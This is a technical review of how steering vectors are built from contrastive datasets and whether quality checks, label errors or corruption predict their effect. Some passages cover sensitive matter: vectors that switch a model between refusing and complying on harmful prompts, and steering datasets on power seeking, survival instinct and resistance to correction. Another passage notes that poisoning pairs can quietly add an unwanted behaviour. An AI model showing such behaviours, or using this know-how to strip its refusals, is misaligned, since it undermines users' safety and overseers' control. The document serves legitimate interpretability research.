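# Do Dataset Quality Checks Predict Whether a Steering Vector Works?

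## Steering vectors, probes and the checks made on their data

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a developer adds to a language model's internal state while the model runs, to make some behaviour more or less likely. The behaviour might be refusing requests, flattering the user (sycophancy), or preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. The model's weights stay the same, and the developer can remove the vector at any time.

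Most steering vectors come from a dataset of paired examples, in which one text of each pair shows the behaviour and the other does not. Practitioners check the dataset before they rely on it, because poor examples produce a poor vector. Some checks count words, while others measure how far apart the two kinds of example are in the model's activations. All of them take far less work than steering the model and scoring its outputs, but they are useful only if their results agree with those scores.

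### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, looks up a vector for each, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer computes an update from the tokens up to that point and adds it to the vector there. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports steering experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers and vectors with 4,096 entries. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

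The running vector at a token position is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. In the steering literature, "activation" usually means the value of that sum after a given layer. A layer affects later layers only through the residual stream, and its output stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Steering can work because a vector that a developer adds after layer 13, for example, enters the sum just as a layer's output would, and every later layer computes with it.

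Steering also requires the behaviour to correspond to a direction in activation space, so that moving an activation further along that direction strengthens the behaviour. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode many features this way. Braun separates a weak version, on which some features are approximately directions, from a strong version that covers nearly all of them, and calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for models of this type. Steering requires only the weak version, as long as the behaviour in question is one of the features it covers. If it is not, cleaning the dataset will not produce a good vector.

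### From a contrastive pair to a vector

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method, contrastive activation addition. It uses contrastive pairs, each made up of two texts that ideally differ only in whether they show the target behaviour. The method averages the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise, whereas an earlier method used a single pair of prompts.

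Braun works through an item from a dataset on myopic reward, the preference for a smaller payment now over a larger one later. The question offers a choice between (A) 100 dollars after a week and (B) 10 dollars now. The positive text consists of the question, the options and the words "Answer: (B". The negative text is the same but ends in "(A". The model processes each text once, without generating anything. The researcher stores the residual stream after layer 13 at the position of the answer letter, 4,096 numbers for each text. Subtracting the A numbers from the B numbers gives the change in the model's internal state when the impatient answer replaces the patient one.

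Much of that change is unrelated to patience, because it includes the difference between the letters A and B. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore randomise which letter stands for the behaviour. The letter difference is then added in about half the pairs and subtracted in the rest, so it largely cancels in the average. But averaging removes only differences that are unrelated to the label. If the impatient option is usually shorter, the vector can still partly reflect length.

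The average over all pairs is the mean difference:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here xᵢ is the question, yᵢ⁺ the answer that shows the behaviour, yᵢ⁻ the answer that does not, a(·) the activation at the chosen layer and position, and N the number of pairs (250 by default in Braun's experiments). Averaging the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting gives the same vector, v = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Re-pairing the examples at random therefore leaves v unchanged, but Braun points out that it changes the result of any check computed on individual pairs.

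A vector can also be computed from the same activations by taking the direction along which the pair differences vary most, or the weights of a classifier that separates positive from negative activations. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a formal reason for preferring the mean difference. Among all constant vectors v, it minimises the average of ‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖², the squared distance between a negative activation shifted by v and its positive partner. This is a general property of averages, so it holds for any dataset with finite means, whatever its quality. It concerns distances between activations and does not guarantee any particular model output. The error on a particular pair can also be large even when the average error is small.

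To steer, the developer replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

h + λv

where λ is the steering strength. At λ = 1, an activation that sat exactly at the negative mean lands on the positive mean, and a negative λ pushes away from the behaviour. Details differ between papers. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, whereas Tan and colleagues add it at the last token. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, first shrink the vector to length 1 and then scale the push by the length of the activation itself. A strength of 1 in one paper is therefore not a strength of 1 in another.

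### Reading with a direction and changing with it

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a model's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, developed the idea by fitting a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer in image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe measures the network without affecting it.

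A linear probe consists of a direction w and a threshold. Its score for an activation h is wᵀh, the sum of the products of matching entries in w and h. If the score exceeds the threshold, the probe classifies the text as positive. Researchers often find w by logistic regression, which adjusts the direction until it sorts the training examples well. To tell true statements from false ones, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also tried a simpler method. They set w to the mean difference, which makes the probe direction the same as the steering vector, and mapped the score to the range from 0 to 1.

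The same direction can therefore be used both to read an activation and to change it. Suppose activations had only two entries, with h = (2, 5) and w = (1, 0). The probe score is 2. Steering along w with λ = 3 moves the activation to (5, 5) and raises the score to 5. Adding λw to any activation raises the score by λ‖w‖², whatever w is, so a higher probe score at the steered layer is no evidence that the behaviour changed. A probe only has to give positive and negative texts different scores, but steering works only if the later layers respond to the added vector as intended, which can be checked only in the model's output.

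### Measuring the effect

The usual measure of that response comes from Tan and colleagues, who found that it varies widely between datasets. On a two-option question, they take the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the one that does not. A difference of 0 means the two options are equally likely, and a difference of 2 gives the positive option about 88% of the probability the two share. They use logits rather than probabilities because, without the softmax, the effect of a push is more likely to be linear. They add λ times the vector v at seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5, average the logit difference over held-out questions at each value, and fit a line. Steerability is the slope of this line, or the change in average logit difference per unit of λ. A slope near zero means the vector has little effect, and a negative slope means it pushes the model away from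 the behaviour. A longer vector gives a bigger push at the same λ, so part of a steep slope may come from length alone.

Researchers can also fit the same slope to a single question. If the slope is negative, the vector moves the behaviour the wrong way on that input, and the example is called anti-steerable. Braun's version of the criterion counts an example as anti-steerable if its logit difference is lower with steering than without. Such examples may be impossible to detect from the average. A dataset has a steerability of 2 if every example has a slope of 2, but also if half the examples have a slope of 5 and the other half a slope of −1. A developer who needs the vector to work on every input would accept only the first dataset.

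The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the probe does no better than chance.

Researchers use correlations to compare a check with an outcome across many datasets. Pearson's r measures how closely the two follow a straight line, from −1 when the points lie exactly on a falling line to 1 when they lie exactly on a rising one. A few extreme datasets can change it a lot. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks instead of values, so it reaches 1 whenever the check and the outcome put the datasets in the same order, even if the relation is curved.

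### The three families of checks

Checks on the text do not need the model. The simplest measure how often the positive answer is option (A), how long the positive and negative texts are, and how many of each contain a negation. They look for surface cues, which are features of the wording that reveal the label without the intended property. A more systematic check trains a classifier only on such features. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) does this for the answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of true and false answers to questions, using a logistic regression on six surface features, including word count, negation count and the rate of hedging words. It keeps each question's pair of answers together when splitting the data, so that the classifier never trains on one answer and is tested on the other. If a classifier this simple can predict the labels, a probe or a steering vector may have picked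 up the same cues.

Checks on geometry use the activations that the developer has already recorded to build the vector. Panickssery and colleagues project these activations onto two dimensions and inspect the clusters by eye. With multiple-choice pairs, the points always split by answer letter, so they check whether the points also split by behaviour. Other researchers use numerical measures. A separation metric measures how far apart the positive and negative activations lie relative to their spread. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector, and it is high when the differences all point the same way. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) ask more generally whether any function of the training activations predicts how well the vector will perform.

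The remaining checks concern the choice of layer. Trying all 22 layers that Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) consider in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, at five strengths each, would take 110 steered runs for each behaviour in each model. To reduce the number of runs, they compute a separation metric at every layer and steer only where it is highest. Another candidate metric is logit-lens accuracy, which is how often a layer's activations, passed straight through the model's output matrix, already give the correct next token. Hundia and colleagues note that this requires a behaviour with one known correct token, which sycophancy, for example, lacks.

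### What a check has to forecast

Answer choices are the easiest outcome to measure because this only requires comparing the logits of two tokens. Besides the slope, researchers report how often the positive option gets the higher logit, which Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call the percentage steered in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*. This percentage changes only when steering changes which option has the higher logit, so a vector can shift every logit and leave the percentage the same.

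Generated text is closer to what users see, but it has no answer letter, so someone has to judge whole responses. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how much of the behaviour each response displayed, from 1 to 10. If the training examples are also free text, the method for computing the vector changes too, because there is no longer an obvious token at which to record the activation. Hundia and colleagues compare the average activation over the response, the activation at its last token, and the activation at the last token before the response begins.

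For probes, the outcome is detection on new data, meaning texts from a different source or format than the training set. Marks and Tegmark built their datasets to allow this test. For example, they can train a probe on statements that place cities in countries, then test it on the same statements with "not" inserted or on statements about the meaning of Spanish words.

A check is useful only if it ranks datasets or layers as a real test of the relevant outcome would. Finding out requires both computing the check and measuring steering or detection performance for the same vectors. The ranking must also suit the decision being made. A metric that ranks datasets correctly at one fixed layer may still pick the wrong layer within a dataset. A high correlation across a mixed collection may come entirely from separating unusable datasets from usable ones, which doesn't help someone choose between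 two usable ones.

A dataset could score well on a quality check and still produce a steering vector that doesn't work. Suppose, for example, that the impatient answer were option (B) in every myopic-reward pair. The positive and negative activations would lie far apart because A and B are easy to distinguish, so the dataset would score highly on a separation metric. But the vector might do little more than make the letter B more likely. Counting how often each letter marks the impatient answer would quickly reveal the problem, and so would steering on questions with the options shuffled.

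## Balance checks and surface cues in the text

Tan and colleagues balanced the answer letters in every dataset they used in their 2024 experiments. Even without the simple problem of unbalanced letters, steering failed on many inputs.

### Forty balanced datasets

Most of their 40 datasets come from Model-Written Evaluations, a collection of test questions that a language model wrote about more than 100 behaviours and personas, with 1,000 questions for each. They used 40% of each dataset to compute the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% to test it, on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. In the persona datasets, where the two options are always "Yes" and "No", they randomised both which word and which letter stood for the behaviour, so all four combinations of word and letter appeared equally often.

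Steerability varied widely, both between datasets and between questions in the same dataset. The slopes for individual questions clustered around a high median in a dataset about accepting a new, neutral goal, but formed two separate clusters in the myopic-reward dataset. In several datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable. When Tan and colleagues repeated the layer search on the worst datasets, the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them, so a badly chosen layer does not explain these results. Braun and co-authors later tried several prompt formats in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). Vectors from every format raised the average logit difference but left a significant fraction of test questions anti-steerable.

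To look for a cause, Tan and colleagues grouped the test questions by the letter and word that stood for the behaviour. The average slope differed greatly between groups, which showed that the format made a difference. The neutral-goal dataset was easier to steer when the behaviour was option B, and a dataset on self-awareness was easier when it was option A. Steering was generally easier when the behaviour was "Yes" rather than "No", with many exceptions. The letter and word explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

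A simple model shows how such a bias can produce anti-steerable examples in balanced data. Suppose each unit of steering strength shifts the logit difference by β towards the behaviour and by π towards the letter B. The slope is then β + π when the behaviour is option B and β − π when it is option A. The letter effect cancels across a balanced dataset, so the average slope is β. But if β = 1 and π = 2, the slopes are 3 and −1, and half the questions are anti-steerable.

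Balancing the letters therefore removes the bias from the average but not from individual questions. Tan and colleagues conclude that the bias is "not fixable by simple dataset debiasing". Recalibrating the logits does not help either, because it changes the model's starting preference for a letter but not the slope. A developer can detect the bias by comparing slopes between the letter groups, but only after steering the model.

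Tan and colleagues also found that datasets which steered well in Llama tended to steer well in Qwen, with a Spearman correlation of 0.769. This result is more encouraging for dataset checks, which could not predict steerability if it depended mainly on the model. However, each dataset covers a different behaviour, so the correlation may reflect how models represent these behaviours rather than how good the examples are. Tan and colleagues mention both as possible reasons why some datasets barely steer at all.

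In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) computed refusal vectors from seven safety datasets, using 128 refusals and 128 compliant responses each time. They measured the share of prompts on which a vector could switch the model between refusing and complying, averaged over harmful and harmless prompts. Depending on the dataset, this share ranged from 0.730 to 0.990 on Tülu 3 8B, a model with public fine-tuning data, and from 0.667 to 0.960 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All seven samples had the same size and class balance, so class counts cannot explain any of the difference.

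### Why balancing leaves the wording untouched

Balancing class counts and shuffling options don't change the wording of any answer. If positive answers average 12 words and negative answers average 7, they still do after shuffling.

Suppose the activation difference for pair i is roughly

dᵢ = b + sᵢp + cᵢq + noise

where b is the effect of the behaviour, p the effect of the letter and q the effect of one extra word. The sign sᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on which letter marks the behaviour, and cᵢ is the number of extra words in the positive answer. Shuffling makes the average of sᵢ close to 0, so p drops out of the steering vector. The average of cᵢ is 5, so the vector becomes approximately b + 5q. Adding more pairs of the same kind reduces the noise but leaves 5q in place.

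In free-text pairs, each text contains only one answer, so a difference in length can affect the activations directly. In multiple-choice pairs, both texts contain both options, so length has a less direct effect, but the vector may partly encode a preference for the longer option.

### The six-feature audit

Detecting such a cue requires measuring the wording itself. For the audit in *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo and colleagues describe each answer by six numbers:

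- the number of negations
- whether the answer opens with a negation
- the rate of hedging words
- the number of words
- the average word length
- the variety of the vocabulary, as the ratio of distinct words to all words

They put the features on a common scale and then fit the logistic regression, which does not take the question as input. They divide the questions into five groups, keeping each question's two answers together, then train on four groups and test on the fifth, repeating this until each group has been the test set.

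The two-answer version of TruthfulQA has 790 questions and 1,580 answers. The classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715. Negation was the main cue. The AUROC fell to 0.641 when the negation count was removed, and to 0.592 when both negation features were removed. This is partly because TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and the true answer to such a question is often a denial. Still, a steering vector from these pairs could push the model towards denying things in general, which would raise its TruthfulQA score without making it more truthful.

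Namjoo and colleagues found larger cues in two of the 13 other benchmarks they audited. HaluEval QA, which pairs accurate answers with made-up ones, had an AUROC of 0.973. Its made-up answers average 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3, so length alone nearly identifies the label. MedHallu, a medical benchmark of the same type, reached 0.821. Word count alone gave 0.710, so other features of the wording also helped distinguish the answers. PIQA, a test of physical common sense, scored 0.509, close to chance.

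Cues also spread when people reuse data. Of HaluBench's 14,900 test examples, 10,000 come directly from HaluEval QA, and the audit scores 0.971 on that portion. A developer who turned any of these benchmarks into contrastive pairs would copy the cue into them.

### Removing the worst pairs

Audit-Prune, the cleaning procedure in the same paper, removes the pairs that most strengthen the cues. It gives each pair i the score

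bᵢ = Σ_f |β_f| · |Δz_{i,f}| · 1{Δz_{i,f} · Δz̄_f > 0}

The sum runs over the six features. β_f is the classifier's weight on feature f, Δz_{i,f} is the standardised gap between the correct and incorrect answers in pair i, and Δz̄_f is the average gap over the dataset. The last factor is 1 if the pair's gap has the same sign as the average gap, and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose correct answers generally contain more negations and words, and the classifier's weights are 0.8 for negation and 0.3 for length. In one pair, the correct answer is 2 standard deviations higher on negation but 1 standard deviation shorter. The pair's score is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, with nothing added for length because that difference is opposite to the general trend.

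The algorithm deletes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier, and repeats until the AUROC falls to a chosen limit. It then restores any deleted pairs that do not push the AUROC back above the limit. Refitting matters, since Namjoo and colleagues could not get the AUROC below 0.583 when they computed the scores only once and deleted pairs in that order.

With a limit of 0.53, Audit-Prune reduced TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476 and the AUROC from 0.715 to 0.528. Random subsets of 476 pairs stayed at 0.715, so the drop came from the choice of pairs. But because the algorithm selected pairs to lower the AUROC, the low value is weak evidence that the data is clean. Other features might reveal cues that these six miss, and a low score, in the paper's words, "does not certify the subset as free of leakage".

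A better test is whether classifiers trained on the cleaned data behave differently. Namjoo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal representations of nine models, using either the full TruthfulQA or the version with the cues removed. They tested the classifiers on 131 new questions where the false answers had the wording typical of true ones. Cleaning raised accuracy from 26.7% to 45.0% with Llama 3.2 3B and from 42.7% to 63.4% with SmolLM2 1.7B, and the gain was statistically significant for five of the nine models. On another 131 questions with natural wording, cleaning made no significant difference for any model. Both tests concern detection, and the paper contains no steering experiments.

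### A steering dataset with a length cue

Ogasawara and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the six-feature audit, ran a similar audit on a dataset they had built for steering. It contains 1,000 sets of five responses, ranging from very cold (−2) to very warm (+2). The researchers instructed the language models that wrote the responses to keep the facts, advice and degree of agreement the same at all five levels. Cold replies tend to be short, so the researchers also varied and constrained length to keep the vector from encoding length along with warmth.

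The length control only partly worked. The very warm response was longer than the very cold one in 79.5% of the sets, by 7.7 words on average. A classifier trained on seven surface features, covering length, punctuation and the use of pronouns such as "we" and "you", sorted responses into cold, neutral and warm with 65.6% accuracy, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common class. Word count alone reached 48.3%. A classifier that used the actual words reached 74.3%, so the seven features captured much of the information about warmth that the full vocabulary provided. Some of these surface differences are hard to avoid, since a warm reply may naturally address the reader as "you".

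Ogasawara and colleagues report that the dataset still "produced effective warmth steering". With the warmth vector added at full strength, the model preferred the warm answer on 66.0% of test questions, up from 61.5%. The gain is modest and its cause is uncertain. The vector and the test questions both used the very warm and very cold responses from this dataset, so the warm answer was usually longer in the test too. A vector that only made the model favour longer answers could also have raised the score. The researchers did not compare the warmth vector with one from length-matched pairs, which could have distinguished the two explanations.

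They recommend an audit of the answers alone as "a natural acceptance gate for steering datasets". Such audits are not yet routine, even for data from the same research group. *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face*, a page listing the group's data, includes three steering datasets of about 1,000 pairs each, on conciseness, positivity and formality, but gives surface-audit results only for the truthfulness benchmarks. For conciseness, the developer wants the answers to differ in length.

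### What a pair-linting tool checks

Practitioners' tools run simpler tests. The *CLI reference* for steerkit, a Python toolkit that builds probes and steering vectors, describes a command called lint-pairs. It checks a dataset file for common mistakes, much as a linter checks program code. It doesn't load a model, so a developer can run it after every edit to the dataset.

| Check | What triggers it | Severity |
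|---|---|---|
| Empty dataset | There are no pairs | Error |
| Empty field | A pair lacks its prompt or one of its responses | Error |
| Exact duplicate | Two pairs are identical | Warning |
| Uniform positives | More than 50% of the positive responses are identical | Warning |
| Cross-class leakage | The same text is positive in one pair and negative in another | Warning |
| Length skew | One side averages more than 3 times as many characters as the other | Warning |
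| Short response | A response has fewer than 20 characters | Warning |
| Repeated prompt | Several pairs share a prompt | Note, or warning above 10% of the dataset |
| Common prefix | All positive responses share their first 30 or more characters | Note |

An error stops the process, while a warning stops it only if the developer asks for strict checking. Several of these checks catch defects such as empty fields and duplicates. The length check is much coarser than a classifier. If every positive response had 27 words and every negative one had 20, the ratio would be about 1.35 and the tool would give no warning, but a classifier could identify every label from word count alone. None of the nine checks counts negations, hedging words or answer letters.

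A warning can also be harmless. The refusal dataset that comes with steerkit triggers two warnings because 65% of its positive responses are the sentence "I can't help with that." and its negative responses are 16.4 times as long as the positive ones. The developers left both in to keep the probe focused. Refusals are usually shorter than helpful answers, so matching their lengths exactly would make the examples less natural. Whether a length difference is a flaw depends on the behaviour, which a fixed threshold does not account for.

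steerkit's *Concept gallery* recommends pairs that share a prompt and differ mainly in the target behaviour. It also advises developers to check, after linting, how well the two sides separate on held-out examples, and then to test steering on prompts from outside the dataset.

### Whether the text predicts the steering

In theory, a failed audit matters because a surface cue can raise a dataset's other quality scores while making the steering vector less aligned with the behaviour. Suppose the positive and negative activations differ by 1 unit along the behaviour's direction and by 3 units along an unrelated length direction, with a spread of 1 in both. The length cue increases the distance between the two means from 1 to √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2, so the flawed dataset would score about three times as high on a separation metric. Directional agreement could rise too, because the pairs share the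 length difference. But the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the behaviour's direction would drop from 1 to about 0.32.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured the effect of such a cue on steering by deliberately adding a confound. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates steered text from 0 to 2 on concept, fluency and instruction following. They sorted the instructions into five topics and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They computed a vector from each dataset by subtracting the average of all class means from the mean of the target concept.

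Skewing the data reduced the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306, a drop of 46%. The skewed vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so about 72% of its squared length (0.849²) lay along that direction. When the researchers subtracted that part, the score rose to 0.583, slightly above the result for the balanced data, so the topic component accounts for essentially the whole loss.

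This is the clearest evidence that an imbalance in the text can damage steering, but it comes from an extreme case. The confound was topic, which affects the content of a whole response, and a difference of a few words or an extra negation might do much less harm. The experiment also doesn't show how large an imbalance has to be before steering suffers, so it can't justify a particular threshold, such as a length ratio of 3 or an AUROC of 0.53.

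Xenos and colleagues propose cleaning the vector instead of the dataset. Their method, which needs no topic labels, keeps only the part of the vector that lies in directions where the target concept varies more than the other concepts. It scored 0.543 on the skewed data. On ordinary AxBench data, without a planted confound, it beat the standard mean difference by 75% to 151% across three models. Hidden confounds in ordinary datasets could explain part of that gain, but so could the method's extra settings, which the researchers tuned for each concept.

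*Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) describes another way to clean the vector. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, to find and subtract irrelevant features. Both methods could fix a vector built from a flawed dataset, but neither tests whether auditing the text would have predicted the flaw.

Some researchers select examples by criteria other than wording. *SafeSteer* (2025) keeps the half of the pair differences that are largest in activation space, on the grounds that small ones carry little information about harm. If a surface cue caused the largest differences, this filter would keep the worst pairs. Bodin and colleagues ranked examples by how likely each was to have been in the model's training data. On Tülu 3, vectors from the top-ranked examples did about as well as vectors from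 random subsets of the same size, and on Llama 3.1 they did worse. So a plausible selection rule can fail to improve steering, and the failure showed only in the comparison with random subsets.

As of December 2026, a search found no published study that removes surface cues from an existing steering dataset and measures steering before and after, or that computes a surface-audit score for many steering datasets and correlates it with their steerability. Whether these audits predict steering success is therefore unknown. A failed audit is a reason to inspect the pairs and to test the vector on examples where the cue is absent or reversed. Passing an audit is much weaker evidence, because mislabelled pairs can have perfectly matched wording and the model may not represent the behaviour as a direction.

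## Label errors and the stability of the vector

A mislabelled pair has its positive and negative examples swapped, so its activation difference enters the average with the wrong sign. The harm depends on how many pairs are mislabelled and whether the errors are random.

### Random errors shorten the vector

Let dᵢ be the activation difference of pair i with correct labels, and let v be the average of these differences. Suppose each pair has a probability ε of having its two texts swapped, whatever the texts contain. A swap turns dᵢ into −dᵢ, so the expected contribution of the pair is (1 − ε)dᵢ − εdᵢ. Averaging over all pairs gives

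E[v_ε] = (1 − 2ε)v

Swapping the labels in a fraction ε of the pairs, up to half, multiplies the steering vector by 1 − 2ε, which shortens it without changing its direction. Swapping 20% of the pairs leaves 60% of the length, swapping 40% leaves 20%, and swapping half leaves nothing. The same factor applies to unpaired data with equally many texts on each side, if each text has a probability ε of carrying the wrong label. A developer can compensate with a higher steering strength λ. With 20% errors, λ = 1.67 gives the same push as λ = 1 with clean labels.

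A vector computed from a limited number of pairs also contains noise, which label errors don't shrink. Suppose the noise is perpendicular to v and a fifth as long. The computed vector then has a cosine similarity with the true direction of 0.98 with clean labels, 0.95 with 20% errors and 0.71 with 40%. Restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, or 2.8 times as many at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

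The derivation fails when errors are systematic, meaning that they are more common in some kinds of pair than in others. For example, suppose half the myopic-reward questions are about money and half are about food, and the activation differences for the two topics are equally long but perpendicular. If a labeller gets every money question right but swaps the labels on 40% of the food questions, the overall error rate is 20%. The money part of the vector keeps its full length, while the food part shrinks to a fifth of its length. The resulting vector has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the correct one, and changing the steering strength cannot correct its direction.

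### Steering with damaged datasets

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, corrupted up to 40% of the training pairs and measured the effect on steering. They tested Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 and OLMo 2 7B Instruct on six behaviours: coordination with other AIs, myopic reward, power seeking, survival instinct, resistance to correction, and wealth seeking. Steering worked well for all six with clean data. Each dataset had 800 pairs for training and 200 for testing, and the researchers repeated every condition three times. Their main outcome was the average logit difference between the two answers.

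They compared three kinds of damage. In some runs they replaced pairs with strings of random characters, in others they swapped the labels, and in the rest they mixed in pairs from one of the other behaviours.

Random text had little effect on steering. It shortened the vector but left its direction almost unchanged, as expected, because random text on both sides adds nothing to the difference on average. If a fraction ε of the data is damaged this way, the expected length is (1 − ε) times the original. At 30% damage, the vector keeps about 70% of its length with random text but only 40% with swapped labels.

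Swapping labels significantly harmed steering for most behaviours once more than 20% of the pairs were swapped. The vector again changed mostly in length and only slightly in direction. Anderson and colleagues always used the strength that worked best for the clean vector, so a shorter vector changed the model's activations less. They note that retuning the strength could avoid nearly all of this loss. The strength they used was also near the top of the range in which steering still improved. If the effect levels off there, that could explain why swapping 20% of the labels did not do more damage, even though it shortened the vector by 40%.

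Mixing in pairs from another behaviour also changed the direction, and the effect depended on the cosine similarity between the two behaviours' clean vectors. When the vectors pointed in roughly opposite directions, as with coordination and resistance to correction (−0.67), the mixture weakened steering towards the intended behaviour. When they were similar, as with coordination and power seeking (0.80), the changes were smaller and less consistent, and steering sometimes improved. Deliberate corruption is a more serious risk than accidental errors, because it can add an unwanted behaviour without weakening the intended one much.

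Across all these conditions, steering mostly still worked when 10–20% of the pairs were corrupted. A language model's ratings of free-text answers broadly agreed with the logit results but were noisier. A few mislabelled pairs are therefore unlikely to explain why a vector fails. However, the experiment covers only behaviours that steer well, and fewer errors may be enough to disrupt steering when the dataset's signal is weak.

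### What a robust mean repairs

The ordinary mean weights every activation equally, so outliers can shift it a lot. Anderson and colleagues replaced it with the Lee–Valiant estimator, which finds the central part of the data and takes an average that gives less weight to points farther outside it. They applied the estimator separately to the positive and negative activations and took the difference between the two results.

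With up to 30% random text in the data, the robust vector steered as well as a vector computed from the clean pairs alone. With swapped labels, it nearly matched the clean vector except when 40% of the labels were swapped. It did this by restoring much of the lost length, while its direction stayed about the same as that of the ordinary mean. On undamaged data, using the robust vector instead of the ordinary mean made almost no difference.

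The estimator was less reliable when the foreign pairs came from a similar behaviour. In one case it treated genuine examples as outliers and moved the vector closer to the wrong behaviour. Other robust estimators, including the median of means, mostly did no better than the ordinary mean, and some found no outliers. Anderson and colleagues suspect that activations violate the assumptions behind these methods, partly because the activations have more dimensions than there are examples. Training on 8,068 pairs instead of 800 did not change the overall result.

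### Filtering by a judge model

Developers can also try to remove bad examples before computing the vector. This matters most when the model writes the examples, as with persona vectors. These are steering vectors for character traits such as malice or humour. Developers prompt the model to show the trait in some responses and the opposite in others. They label each response according to its prompt, so a response is mislabelled whenever the model fails to follow its instructions.

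A second model, the judge, scores each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. The pipeline in *Neural Transparency* (2025) keeps responses to the positive prompt that score above 50 and responses to the negative prompt that score below 50. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, also require a coherence score above 50. They extracted vectors for four traits at many stages of OLMo 3 7B's training, and they call filtering "required" for a meaningful direction, especially early in training, when the model writes poorly.

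Their experiments show that the labels matter. As a control, they flipped each label in the filtered data with probability 0.5, so 1 − 2ε = 0, and rescaled the resulting vector to the length of the real one. The control vector had almost no steering effect, while the real vector's effect was 3 to 10 times as large. Because the lengths were equal, the difference must come from the direction. But an unfiltered dataset would normally have far fewer errors than 50%, so the control doesn't show how much the filter contributes.

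Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the share of responses that passed the filter did not track how strongly the vectors steered. After the failed responses were removed, vectors from training stages with a low pass rate could steer as strongly as those from later stages.

In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) compared a stricter filter with human judgments. They had Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct act out both ends of 385 trait scales, such as joyful to miserable, and discarded every response that scored between 30 and 70. Four people then read a sample of 100 responses without knowing the prompt. Of the responses the filter kept, 79% matched the intended end of the scale, 15% were ambiguous and 6% showed the opposite. If the ambiguous responses add nothing on average and the errors are random, the vector keeps 0.79 − 0.06 = 73% of its length.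 Based on Anderson and colleagues' results, steering should still work despite this loss.

Filtering also revealed prompts that did not work. When the prompt named only the trait, 37% of 402 scales had too few responses left at one or both ends. Of these scales, 54 had a harmful end, and for a third of those the model produced too few usable responses at that end. Adding a fictional character known for the trait to the prompt reduced the overall share to 4% and the share for harmful ends to zero.

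Tightening the thresholds to 20 and 80, or to 10 and 90, hardly changed how the trait directions related to one another. However, Geng and colleagues chose these smaller sets from responses that had already passed the first filter, so the comparison cannot show the effect of the first filter. They also did not test steering.

### A direct test of filtering

Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) compared steering with and without a filter in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, though their filter used repeated generation instead of a judge. They wanted to stop a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from rechecking its work too often. An existing method finds rechecking by looking for paragraphs that contain words like "wait" or "verify", and it found 541 instances in the model's answers to 100 mathematics problems.

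For each paragraph where the behaviour appeared, Zhuang and colleagues returned the model to the text just before it and let the model continue ten times. The behaviour never came back in 292 cases, and it came back in at least eight of the ten continuations in only 36 cases (6.7%). On average, it came back in 16.7% of continuations.

They model the activation at a detected moment b as

h_b = z_b δ + context + noise

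where δ is the direction of the behaviour and z_b is 1 if the model is really committed to the behaviour and 0 if not. A false detection adds nothing to the signal, whereas a swapped label subtracts from it. If the context cancels, the expected vector is p̄δ, where p̄ is the average probability of commitment. With p̄ = 0.167, only a sixth of the possible signal remains.

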